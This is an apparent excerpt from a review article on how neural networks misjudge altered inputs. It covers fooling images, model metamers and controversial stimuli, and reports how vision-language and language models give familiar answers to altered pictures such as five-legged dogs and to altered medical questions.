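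Researchers tried adding the fooling pictures to the training set under a separate label. For the digit network, 15 rounds of this gave no protection, because the search always found new pictures that fooled it. For AlexNet, one round cut the median confidence in the fooling pictures from 88.1% to 11.7%, perhaps because patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. Some of the pictures also fooled other networks. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the pictures bred to fool GoogLeNet, far more than guessing among 1,000 labels would produce.

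### Whether people can guess the labels

Nguyen and colleagues called the pictures unrecognisable but did not formally test this with people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments, most with about 200 people. They told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. In one experiment, they instead asked people to label the pictures themselves. They also used other kinds of adversarial image, including altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with a misleading surface.

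They mainly reported the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often the average person agreed. The table shows both measures.

| Pictures and task | People above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
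| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: choose your own label from 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: match one of 8 pictures to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: choose from 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch: choose from 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with a misleading surface: choose from 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

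The two measures differ most in the tests with 48 labels. Random guessing produces one match in 48 pictures on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. By this method, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 people matched the network on half or more of the pictures.

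Agreement also varied greatly between pictures, and on 21 of the 48 it was no better than chance. Dujmović and colleagues found that a few pictures, such as one of a chain-link fence, looked like the thing in the label. Others had a colour or curve that fitted the label but also fitted several other labels. The researchers suspected that people were using these superficial features to rule out wrong answers, and ran five experiments of their own.

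1. They showed 200 people ten of the patterns with four labels each. When the three wrong labels came at random from Zhou and Firestone's list, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also suited the picture, this fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For an orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", for instance, the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".
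2. They exchanged each pattern for another that the network labelled just as confidently. People agreed with the network well above chance on the patterns that an earlier group had picked as most like the object, and below chance on those picked as least like it.
3. They compared pictures bred to fool the ImageNet network with pictures bred to fool the digit network. With ten options, agreement was 26% for the ImageNet pictures and close to the expected 10% for the digit pictures. On static made for the digit network, people were guessing.
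4. They made new static pictures for AlexNet and ResNet-18 and asked people which of three matched a label. Agreement was at chance, and no single picture did significantly better.
5. They chose 20 pictures that ten networks labelled confidently and mostly in the same way. With suitable wrong labels, people chose the networks' label less often than chance, although two networks picked at random agreed more than 90% of the time.

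Both papers are right about their own questions. People can extract some information about a network's answer from many of these pictures, which disproves the claim that the pictures are meaningless to them. But this information is weak and mostly narrows the answer to a group of labels. The researchers chose the competing labels in the first and fifth experiments subjectively, and a deliberately tempting wrong label can push agreement below what people would show in an open task. However, the network ranked its label above all 999 others, including tempting ones, so a test with tempting labels is closer to the network's task.

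Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that people truly recognised most of the pictures. They also noted that the networks had to pick a label, which may excuse the networks' answers. This doesn't help someone who has to predict a network's mistakes, because they would not have a short list containing the network's answer.

### How to make a model metamer

A fooling picture is under a network's control only at the end, where the label comes out. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked inside networks to find out where they stop distinguishing things that people can tell apart. The word "metamer" comes from research on colour vision, where two physically different mixtures of light can look identical because the eye responds to them in the same way. A model metamer is an artificial input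 that a model represents almost exactly as it does a natural one. The method works for both pictures and sounds:

1. Choose a natural photograph or recording and one layer of the network, and record the layer's response $A$.
2. Start with random noise and record the layer's response $A'$.
3. Calculate which small change to the noise would bring the two responses closer together, and make that change. The network's parameters stay fixed.
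4. Repeat this 24,000 times, reducing the mismatch $\|A - A'\| / \|A\|$.
5. Keep the result only if the responses match far better than those to unrelated inputs, and if the network gives the same label to both.
6. Ask people to name what they see or hear.

The calculation resembles an adversarial attack with the aim reversed, since it leaves the picture free to change and holds the network's response still.

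Suppose a layer passes on only the average brightness of two neighbouring pixels. The pairs (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5) both give 0.5, so they are metamers for that layer. No later layer can distinguish them, because it receives only the 0.5. A metamer for any layer of these networks is likewise a metamer for every layer after it. Recognition requires discarding detail, such as how a cat is lit. If a network discards only what people also treat as irrelevant, people should still be able to name its metamers.

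### What people saw and heard

Feather and colleagues used ten standard image networks to make metamers of 400 photographs from 16 categories. About 20 people per experiment saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 icons. Metamers from the early layers looked much like the originals, and people named them easily. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance (about 6%) at the last layers, where many of the pictures looked like noise. The networks still named these late metamers as accurately as the original photographs, while people's wrong answers for them showed no reliable pattern.

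The result was the same for speech. Two networks had learned to identify the word in the middle of a two-second recording, and people did the same task by choosing from 793 words. With natural recordings, the online participants did about as well as people in an earlier laboratory test, who had identified about 86% of the words. The online participants recognised far fewer words in metamers from late layers, which sounded like noise.

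Several obvious explanations failed. Networks trained without labels had equally unrecognisable metamers at their last layers, so human labels are not the cause. Training on repainted photographs, which makes networks favour shape over texture, did not make the metamers more recognisable. Adding a preference for smooth pictures to the procedure helped somewhat, but it partly defeats the purpose, because the smoothness then comes from the researchers instead of the network.

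Adversarial training did help in every version tested on image networks. People recognised metamers from these networks' late layers much more often, though still less often than natural photographs. Training with random noise of the same size did not help. For speech, adversarial training worked best when the adversarial changes were applied to a representation of the sound modelled on the inner ear, rather than to the raw sound wave.

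A network's resistance to attack is not a reliable guide to whether people can recognise its metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, the correlation between resistance and recognisability was weak and not statistically significant (0.31). Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted attacks equally well, but people recognised the metamers of one far more often. That version blurred its internal signals before reducing their resolution, which avoids false patterns like the ripples that fine stripes produce on a screen. The improvement was mostly in metamers from its middle layers, and those from its last layers were still hard to recognise.

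### Whether other networks recognise them

Feather and colleagues also tested whether networks could recognise each other's metamers. Other networks generally could not recognise metamers generated from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50, but did better with those from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 layers of image networks and 144 layers of speech networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Most of what makes a metamer unrecognisable therefore seems to be specific to the network it was generated from.

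By contrast, the same adversarial example often fools several networks, apparently because it uses patterns that many networks learn. The metamer procedure probably differs because it leaves in noise that doesn't affect one network but may affect another.

If so, matching several networks at once should remove much of the noise. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) adjusted each picture for one network after another in rotation. With groups of CNNs, this produced recognisable metamers even for late layers, while groups of ordinary vision transformers still failed. Groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking pictures that other models often misnamed. Lukas and colleagues judged the pictures using models and automatic measures of image quality. This is a reasonable substitute for human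 judges, because networks and people agreed closely about metamers in the earlier study, but the results need confirming with people, especially for pictures that look natural and score badly.

People might also have private metamers, which could be noise to everyone else. Nobody can check, because nobody can read out a person's brain activity in enough detail to run the procedure on it. Feather and colleagues reply that recognition systems can avoid the problem, since changes to training and design reduced it in networks. This result does not show that human brains avoid it.

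Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, measure people's metamers more directly. They start with a photograph, change one group of features at a time, and use each person's answers to find how large a change can be before the person notices it. A network supplies only the directions of change. People were less sensitive to changes in features from an early layer than from a late one, which Kamao and colleagues interpret as a worse match between people and the network in early processing. This and the finding that late layers are the problem can both be true, because a network could well be too sensitive in its early layers and not sensitive enough in its late ones. Kamao and colleagues measured which of the network's distinctions people miss, while Feather and colleagues measured which of people's distinctions the network misses.

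### Pictures on which two models disagree

Metamers can show that a network differs from people, but they are an awkward way to choose between two networks. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, made pictures for that purpose. If model A labels a picture "7" and model B labels it "3", people's answers must count against at least one of them. Starting from noise, a program adjusts the picture to raise the score

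$$c = \min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1 - p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1 - p_B(7)\,\}$$

Here $p_A(7)$ is model A's estimate of the probability that the picture contains a 7. Suppose A gives 0.95 for "7" and 0.02 for "3", while B gives 0.90 for "3" and 0.15 for "7". The score is the smallest of 0.95, 1 − 0.02, 0.90 and 1 − 0.15, which is 0.85. It is high only when each model gives a high probability to its own answer and a low probability to the other's. Golan and colleagues required a score of at least 0.75.

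The researchers also addressed the complaint about forced choices. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present, and could rate all ten at zero. The nine models could do the same, because they gave a separate probability for each digit instead of the usual shares adding up to 100%. Models still gave high probabilities to digits in pictures that people found meaningless, including one model whose training included pictures without digits. The fixed list of labels therefore cannot fully explain fooling images.

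The set contained 720 controversial pictures and 100 ordinary digits. People usually agreed with neither model when both were ordinary classifiers. When one was generative, the picture almost always showed a digit that people could read, and that digit was the generative model's answer. The model that best predicted people's ratings had learned what pictures of each digit look like. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that a model of the pictures themselves would be harder to fool.

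The evidence for generative models was less clear on small colour photographs. The best of seven models combined generative training with ordinary classification, and adversarially trained networks came next. But the difference between them was not significant on the controversial pictures alone, and a conventional CNN predicted people's ratings best on ordinary photographs. No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did.

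Adversarially trained networks thus do fairly well with both metamers and controversial pictures. A newer study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), set four attack-resistant models against one another on 1,008 pictures, which an image generator kept object-like, and collected answers from 60 people. People's answers were consistent with one another, but no model agreed with them significantly more often than chance. The study's design may partly explain this. If the comparison counts only the two labels in dispute, every answer that agrees with one model disagrees with the other, so average agreement has to be near 50%. The result would then mean that none of the four models predicted people's answers better than the others, not that all four were useless for predicting them.

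Other researchers extended the method beyond labels in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), using it to compare six models of how alike two faces look. The models made similar predictions for randomly chosen faces but clearly different ones for faces selected for disagreement. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used pictures on the border between two labels to study disagreements between people.

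### Whether such artificial inputs matter in practice

Ordinary accuracy tests cannot detect this, because they contain only natural inputs, on which very different models give the same answers. Nearly all of Golan and colleagues' digit models were close to perfect on ordinary digits. Tests on degraded photographs are not a substitute either, since Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation across 26 image networks between accuracy on such photographs and how recognisable the metamers were to people. But passing the metamer test proves little by itself. A program that merely copied its input would pass, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph.

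A camera is very unlikely to produce one of these pictures by accident, because a computer has to search for a long time to find one. They would matter more if someone made them on purpose. Nguyen and colleagues imagined an intruder showing a face-recognition camera an image of noise, which bystanders might not recognise as an attack, or a website hiding patterns in its background to mislead a search engine. Both scenarios were speculative, and fooling a model through a real camera is harder than fooling it with a digital file, because the pattern has to survive changes in angle, distance and light.

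Even without an attacker, metamers could cause problems in systems that use a network to judge their own output. Feather and colleagues mention signal enhancement, such as cleaning up a noisy recording. If a program adjusts the recording until a speech network responds as it would to clear speech, people may not be able to understand the result.

Systems commonly pass a case to a person when a network's confidence is low. This works only if the network is less confident about inputs unlike its training data, but AlexNet was over 99% confident about some images of static. Natural photographs can cause a milder version of the same failure, as when a network labelled an empty green hillside as grazing sheep. Most of the networks in these experiments were classifiers with a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model can instead reply that a picture shows only static, but it may still not notice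 when something is wrong with a picture, particularly if most of it looks familiar.

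## Familiar things with one detail changed

People who count the legs in a photograph of a five-legged dog soon notice the extra one, but many vision-language models answer "four" when asked how many legs the dog has, another case of under-sensitivity. Researchers use the term "counterfactual image" for a picture of a familiar thing with one defining detail changed. For an ordinary dog, a model can get "four" either from the picture or from its prior, meaning the answer its training makes likely whatever the picture shows. With a five-legged dog the two give different answers, so researchers can tell which one the model used.

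### Five legs and four stripes

For *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built a test from 464 pictures, most of them altered, and showed each in three sizes. They made the animals and logos with AI image generators and drew the rest with code, then checked the pictures by hand and rejected any that were debatable. The generators were biased toward the familiar version, as were the models under test. When the researchers requested an Audi with five rings in its logo, one generator often drew the usual four.

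The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Several earlier tests had included a misleading statement in the question, which made it hard to tell whether the picture or the wording had caused the model's error.

Five models took the test: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The table shows their average results.

| Pictures | What changed | Correct | Familiar answer |
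|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | A third leg on a bird or a fifth on a mammal | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | An extra stripe, ring or similar element | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | Lines or circles that now really differ | 50.87% | 49.05% |
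| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Average | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

In a check on 66 unaltered pictures, all five models recognised every subject and answered correctly. On the main test, about nine out of ten wrong answers were what would have been right for the unaltered subject, such as "four" for a five-legged dog. A model that was merely bad at counting would presumably have answered "three" or "six" for some of the dogs. The perfect score on the unaltered pictures is limited evidence that the models can count, because a model can answer "four" for an ordinary dog from memory.

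The average of 17.05% is also slightly too high, because the row for illusions includes the unaltered versions, on which the familiar answer is correct. Counting only the altered illusions would lower the average to about 13%.

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. Vo and colleagues made the two central circles actually unequal and asked models whether they were equal. They altered five other classic illusions in the same way. The models were right on 78.02% of the original illusions and 23.74% of the altered ones. Each question had only two possible answers, so the models gave the textbook answer about 78% of the time when it was true and 76% of the time when it was false, which means their answers hardly depended on the picture. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was an exception. It usually rejected the textbook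 answer, but almost as often for the originals as for the altered versions. Nobody tested people on these pictures, and some people might misjudge them too.

The patterned grids show that a prior can come from the image itself, not only from training. Cells nearer the centre of each grid held more dots or tally marks, except for one cell that broke the rule. The researchers invented these grids, so the models could not have memorised them. Even so, in 43.45% of their answers, the models gave the number that the surrounding cells suggested.

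Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models answered correctly for every original picture but only 25.11% of the altered ones. When shown a normal animal and its altered copy side by side, they detected a difference in the number of legs in only 11.76% of pairs. These two results are less reliable than the counts because the familiar answer was always "yes", and vision-language models tend to answer "yes" whatever the question.

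### How long people need

The same researchers showed 78 people the animal pictures for a fixed time and then asked them to choose the number of legs from a list. Each person saw five normal animals and five altered ones.

| Viewing time | Correct on altered animals | Familiar answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.00% | 34.44% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.00% | 17.50% |
| 1 second | 82.86% | 14.29% |
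| 2 seconds | 93.75% | 5.00% |

The paper's main text gives a range of about 45% to 96%, which doesn't match these detailed results. People who get only a glimpse make the same mistake as the models, though far less often, and they avoid most of these mistakes when they have two seconds to look. Each group had only 16 to 28 people, so the percentages are rough, but they are so far above the models' 2.12% that this hardly matters. The comparison covers only legs. Nobody measured how well people count the lines on a Go board with an extra line, which could take much longer than two seconds.

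### Newer models and other pictures

The five models date from the first half of 2025. Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, which averaged 30.72%, and Grok-4, which averaged 17.71%. GPT-5 correctly answered 84.72% of the questions about chess pieces but only 4.76% of those about animal legs.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, which came out in mid-2026. Their test has 554 pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. They kept most counts small so that difficulty with large numbers would not explain the errors. Each question offered four numbers, including the true count and the familiar one.

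Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. The models chose the familiar count for 39.1% of the altered pictures, and these answers made up 77% of their errors. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, which anyone can download, scored highest on the altered pictures, at 64.6%. Replacing the four options with an open question lowered the average only slightly, to 46.8%.

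The 17.05% and 49.5% figures come from different sets of pictures, so the rise does not measure progress between 2025 and 2026. Many of the changes in CounterCount are easier to notice, such as a giraffe with five heads. GPT-5's results on the older test are better evidence, and they suggest that progress was real but uneven.

For the human comparison, Alzahrani and colleagues collected 25 answers to each picture and used the most common one. These majority answers were right for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Taking the majority hides individual mistakes. If each person were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of 25 would still be right about 98% of the time. The participants were probably more accurate than that, since they had to pass a trial first. Six of the ten trial pictures were altered, so the participants, unlike the models,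 knew what kind of picture to expect.

On altered pictures, the models' accuracy fell from 69% when there were two parts to count to 20% when there were seven or more. It did not decline this way on normal pictures. If the models had been counting in both cases, accuracy should have fallen with larger numbers in both.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the third test, PriVE-Bench, which goes beyond counting. It also includes pictures with missing parts, such as a camel without its hump, as well as altered fashion logos and everyday objects in the wrong colour. For its medical pictures, the researchers replaced the tumour in one type of brain scan with the same tumour from another type, so that the contrast no longer matched the surrounding tissue. The task was to notice the mismatch, not to make a diagnosis.

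GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the originals and 46.7% on the altered pictures, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. Both gave the familiar answer to about 51% of the altered pictures. These figures probably overstate how often models make this mistake in ordinary use, because Sun and colleagues deliberately mentioned what is normal in the prompts before asking the question. They call it a stress test for this reason. They also tested older models than those in CounterCount and report no human scores.

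So the failure was still common in models released in mid-2026, at least when they answered straight away. In their main test, Alzahrani and colleagues switched off reasoning, the text that some models write before they answer. They tested reasoning on only four of the 16 models, all four downloadable, and it raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 percentage points. Its effect on GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 has not been tested.

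### Weighing the prior against the picture

A model that prefers its prior to the picture is not necessarily reasoning badly. Suppose that, among all the dogs a model might meet in photographs, four legs are 10,000 times as common as five. Suppose also that a particular picture looks 1,000 times as likely if the dog has five legs as it does if the dog has four. Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplication:

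$$\frac{P(4 \mid \text{picture})}{P(5 \mid \text{picture})} = \frac{P(4)}{P(5)} \times \frac{P(\text{picture} \mid 4)}{P(\text{picture} \mid 5)} = \frac{10{,}000}{1} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{10}{1}$$

Suppose that about 1,000 of 10 million photographs of dogs show a fifth leg, and that an observer makes one mistake in every 1,000 photographs. The observer will notice nearly all of the fifth legs, but will also see one in about 10,000 ordinary photographs, perhaps because of a tail or another dog standing behind. So when the observer sees five legs, the odds are still about 10 to 1 that the dog has four. Answering "four" every time can therefore be sensible even when the picture strongly suggests five, because that answer will usually be right.

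The answer depends on where the pictures come from. In a test where half the dogs have five legs, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so the same evidence makes five legs 1,000 times as likely as four. A model that still uses the odds from its training data will get nearly all the altered pictures wrong. The same applies outside the laboratory whenever someone asks about a picture because it may be unusual. For example, a model that reports the number of stripes on the real logo is little help to a customs officer checking shoes for counterfeits.

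Trusting the prior is more reasonable when a part seems to be missing, because something may be hiding it. A dog with only three legs visible in a photograph usually has four. The models in CounterCount gave the familiar count more often when parts had been removed (64–67% of pictures) than when parts had been added (22–36%). However, Alzahrani and colleagues had checked that the relevant region was fully visible in every picture, so there was no good reason to assume a hidden leg in their test.

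The odds in this example are invented, and nobody has shown that models combine a prior with evidence in this way. If they did, a warning should help a great deal. Once a model learns that one picture in ten is altered, the prior odds for four legs fall to 9 to 1, and the same evidence then brings the final odds to about 111 to 1 in favour of five legs. When Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were digitally altered and instructed them to count only what they saw, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by just 4.3 points, to 53.8%. People's majority answers hardly changed, but they were already nearly all correct.

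Vo and colleagues also tried a stronger warning on two models. They showed each model a labelled picture of a normal animal and one of an altered animal, then added the hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, roughly as the calculation would suggest. o4-mini's rose from 0.18% to only 8.30%, even though it gave the familiar count, such as four legs for a five-legged mammal, much less often (13.04% of the time, down from 97.25%). For o4-mini at least, the errors must come partly from weak evidence from the picture as well as from an overly strong prior.

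### Whether the model detects the extra leg

A vision-language model usually has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers and the question to write an answer. Information about the extra leg could be lost in either part. To find out which, Vo and colleagues used a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained on the numbers inside a network to see what information they contain.

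Vo and colleagues got the probe's data by running LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model that anyone can download, on about 6,600 pictures of mammals with four or five legs. The probe could tell four legs from five in 95.26% of new pictures using the encoder's output, and in 89.08% using the last layer of the language model. The complete model was right 49.71% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. The researchers conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it. This differs from the metamers in the previous section, where the network had discarded a distinction that people could see.

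The conclusion needs some caution because the probe was not run on the five main models, whose internal numbers are not public. LLaVA-OneVision-S has a very small language model that may be unusually bad at using what the encoder provides. If the five-legged animals were made by editing four-legged ones, as in the main test, the probe may also have learned to detect traces of editing instead of the number of legs.

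Vo and colleagues partly answered this with a control that used plain drawings of four or five rectangles. The probe was right on 99.42% of them and the complete model on 65.52%. Such drawings have no usual number of rectangles, so the model did better without a strong prior to mislead it. But it still got about a third of them wrong, which again suggests that the model is poor at using the information as well as biased.

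Vo and colleagues also tried to locate the problem by making the subject harder to recognise. They removed the backgrounds that gave it away or replaced them with something quite different. Average accuracy in the five main models rose by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, while the share of familiar answers fell by 40.58 points, to 35.12%. Only about half of the familiar answers that disappeared became correct, and the rest became other mistakes.

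Alzahrani and colleagues tried something similar by blurring everything except the parts to be counted. This raised accuracy by only 4.3 points, perhaps because a leg or ear left in focus is often enough to identify the animal. The researchers compare the models' behaviour to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, which is fast, automatic thinking. On this account, the models quickly recognise the subject and recall a fact about it instead of counting.

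The recognition seems to come mainly from the picture. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference in CounterCount. When Vo and colleagues added names to neutral questions, accuracy fell by an average of 4.75 points in two models. Most of that fall came from the chess pieces, and the results for animals did not change. A name may matter more when the picture alone doesn't suggest the familiar answer.

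A model could also fail by giving too little weight to the part of the picture that matters. Networks of this kind calculate attention weights, which control how much each piece of the input contributes to the next step. On average, these weights seem to matter. Alzahrani and colleagues compared two models' right and wrong answers, and found that the models had given the relevant region more attention when they were right. The difference was 19.6% for Gemma-3-4B and 35.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B. But when Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted the rings in an altered Audi logo, it gave high weights to all five and still answered "four".

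The researchers then artificially increased the models' attention to that region. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points on average across 14 models, even though they tried 12 settings and reported the best one for each model. Too little attention may therefore contribute to the failure, but increasing it closed only a small part of the 42-point accuracy gap between normal and altered pictures.

### Getting a model to look again

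People do better on the five-legged animals when they have more time. Vo and colleagues found that models' accuracy rose with the length of their reasoning up to about 40% and then declined. Familiar answers became steadily rarer as the reasoning got longer, so the decline came from other errors. But the models decided how long to reason, and o3 used no reasoning at all in 36.1% of cases. They may have reasoned longest about the hardest pictures, in which case the decline would not show that long reasoning does harm.

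Simple instructions raised accuracy only slightly, by 2.70 points when the models were told to double-check their answers and by 1.87 points when they were told to ignore prior knowledge. Rereading the same encoded picture may provide little new evidence, whereas a person who looks again can move their eyes to the legs. Neither inconsistency between answers nor low stated confidence was a useful sign of mistakes. When o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered each question five times, they usually repeated the same answer and were right 17.89% of the time on average, but their stated confidence averaged 91.25%.

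Some models can crop a picture or zoom in before answering. With these tools, o4-mini scored 25.08%, compared with 23.18% without them. It used them for only 29.66% of questions, and on those it scored 51.59%. Vo and colleagues infer that the tools work well but that the model is too confident to use them more often. However, o4-mini may have used them on questions where it would have done better anyway.

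In PriVE-Bench, Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the crops and enlargements in advance and giving them to every model. They also tried showing the normal picture next to the altered one. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures alone, followed by the change in percentage points. The last column uses whichever view, crop or enlargement, worked better for each model.

| Model | Altered picture alone | Normal picture added | Crop or enlargement |
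|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | +7.8 | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.6% | +0.7 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 31.6% | +10.1 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.3% | +9.5 | −2.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 27.5% | +4.4 | +0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 37.5% | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 39.7% | −8.0 | −5.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30.5% | +11.4 | −0.7 |

A closer view of the right spot helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but did little for the other models or made them worse. These gains are far smaller than the difference between o4-mini's score when it used tools and its overall score, which supports the suspicion that part of that difference comes from which questions it used tools on. Sun and colleagues also located the right spot for the models, which would have to find it themselves in practice.

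Using a larger model does not reliably fix the problem. Vo and colleagues tested a small and a large version of two downloadable models, and the larger versions gave the familiar answer more often. They suggest that a model with more knowledge has stronger priors. In CounterCount, larger versions generally did better on altered pictures, except for Gemma-3. CounterCount covers more model families and newer ones, so its result is probably the better guide to current models, but neither study found a size at which the problem disappears.

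Training models to point, which means giving the position of each object they count, produced the largest improvement on animal legs. Moondream-2B, which is tiny by current standards, got 74.36% of the altered animals right. Molmo-72B got 48.90% right overall and 90.11% when it pointed. Simply telling the five main models to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy only from 2.12% to 2.80%. Pointing makes it harder to answer from memory, because the model has to give a position in the picture for every leg it counts. However, the three pointing models averaged only 15.22% on the altered logos and 6.15% on the patterned grids, where the five main models had done better.

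## Exam questions and patient messages with altered wording

A language model writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. It can be under-sensitive and give the usual answer to a familiar text even when a change in wording calls for a different one, much as vision-language models counted four legs on a five-legged dog. It can also be over-sensitive and give different medical advice because a patient types in capital letters. Much of the research on both failures concerns medicine. Language models do well on medical exam questions, and health care facilities already use them to draft notes and sort patients' messages by urgency, according to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*.

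### A riddle that no longer needs solving

In a riddle from the 1970s, a car accident injures a boy travelling with his father. At the hospital, the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son!" The solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Many people don't think of this because they assume a surgeon is a man.

Soffer, Sorin and colleagues altered the riddle for *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*, which appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2025. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where some of the researchers work, describes the change. In paraphrase, the altered riddle goes like this:

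> A car accident injures a boy who is travelling with his father. At the hospital, the surgeon, who is the boy's father, says that he can't operate because the boy is his son. Who is the surgeon?

The text now contains the answer, yet some models still answered that the surgeon must be the boy's mother. The original riddle and its solution probably appeared many times in their training data. If so, the models had learned an answer that corrects a human stereotype and repeated it for a changed riddle where it was wrong.

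The researchers found the same failure in a medical case. In a classic ethical dilemma, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. In the altered version, the parents had already agreed to the transfusion, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

Mount Sinai's account shows that these mistakes happen but not how often, because it gives no counts. It also doesn't mention any people answering the altered versions. A doctor who describes a patient's family needs an answer about that family. In a casual chat, though, it may be reasonable to assume that someone who tells the riddle with an odd detail has misremembered it and wants the usual solution.

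### Removing the right answer from exam questions

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) was an early study that altered familiar problems, in this case school mathematics, to find out whether models had really solved them. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did something similar with MedQA, a standard collection of multiple-choice medical questions. They replaced the correct option in each of 100 questions with "None of the other answers". In one question, the original correct option was "Reassurance". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct in each question, and 68 questions remained.

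The researchers gave six models the questions in both forms and told each to reason step by step before answering. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were reasoning models, which developers train specifically to work through problems at length.

| Model | Original questions | Right answer replaced | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% | 8.82 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% | 16.18 |
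| Standard model A | 88.24% | 61.76% | 26.47 |
| Standard model B | 92.65% | 58.82% | 33.82 |
| Standard model C | 85.29% | 48.53% | 36.76 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 38.24 |

Models A, B and C are Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, but the paper's text and table differ on which model got which result.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both forms of a question, because the medical problem hasn't changed. A lower score on the altered form would suggest that the model had matched the original question to a familiar answer. When that answer is missing, such a model picks another plausible-looking option.

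The argument doesn't account for the altered questions being harder. A student can answer an ordinary question by finding the right option more convincing than the others, but has to reject every other option to choose "None of the other answers". Suppose there are three other options and the student confidently rejects each one nine times out of ten. If the errors are independent, the student rejects all three only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. Someone who reasons about every option could therefore lose many points too. No people took the altered test, so we don't know how many points a doctor would lose.

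Difficulty alone doesn't explain the differences between models. DeepSeek-R1 and standard model B scored the same on the original questions, but model B's score fell almost four times as much. Every model was prompted to reason step by step, so the reasoning models' advantage probably comes from their training and not just from writing out reasoning first.

The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 68 questions. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's fall runs from 2.70 to 18.92 points. (Every limit in the paper's table is a multiple of 1/74, so the intervals may come from a slightly larger set of questions.) The researchers ran the tests in March and April 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current models, but they show that it was already much smaller in the reasoning models of that time.

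The result also affects how much a hospital can infer from a high exam score. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* notes that models with excellent scores on medical questions have done less well in simulated clinical work and on real emergency-room cases.

### How often people overlook a swapped name

People also overlook changed details in familiar material. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", even if they know the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

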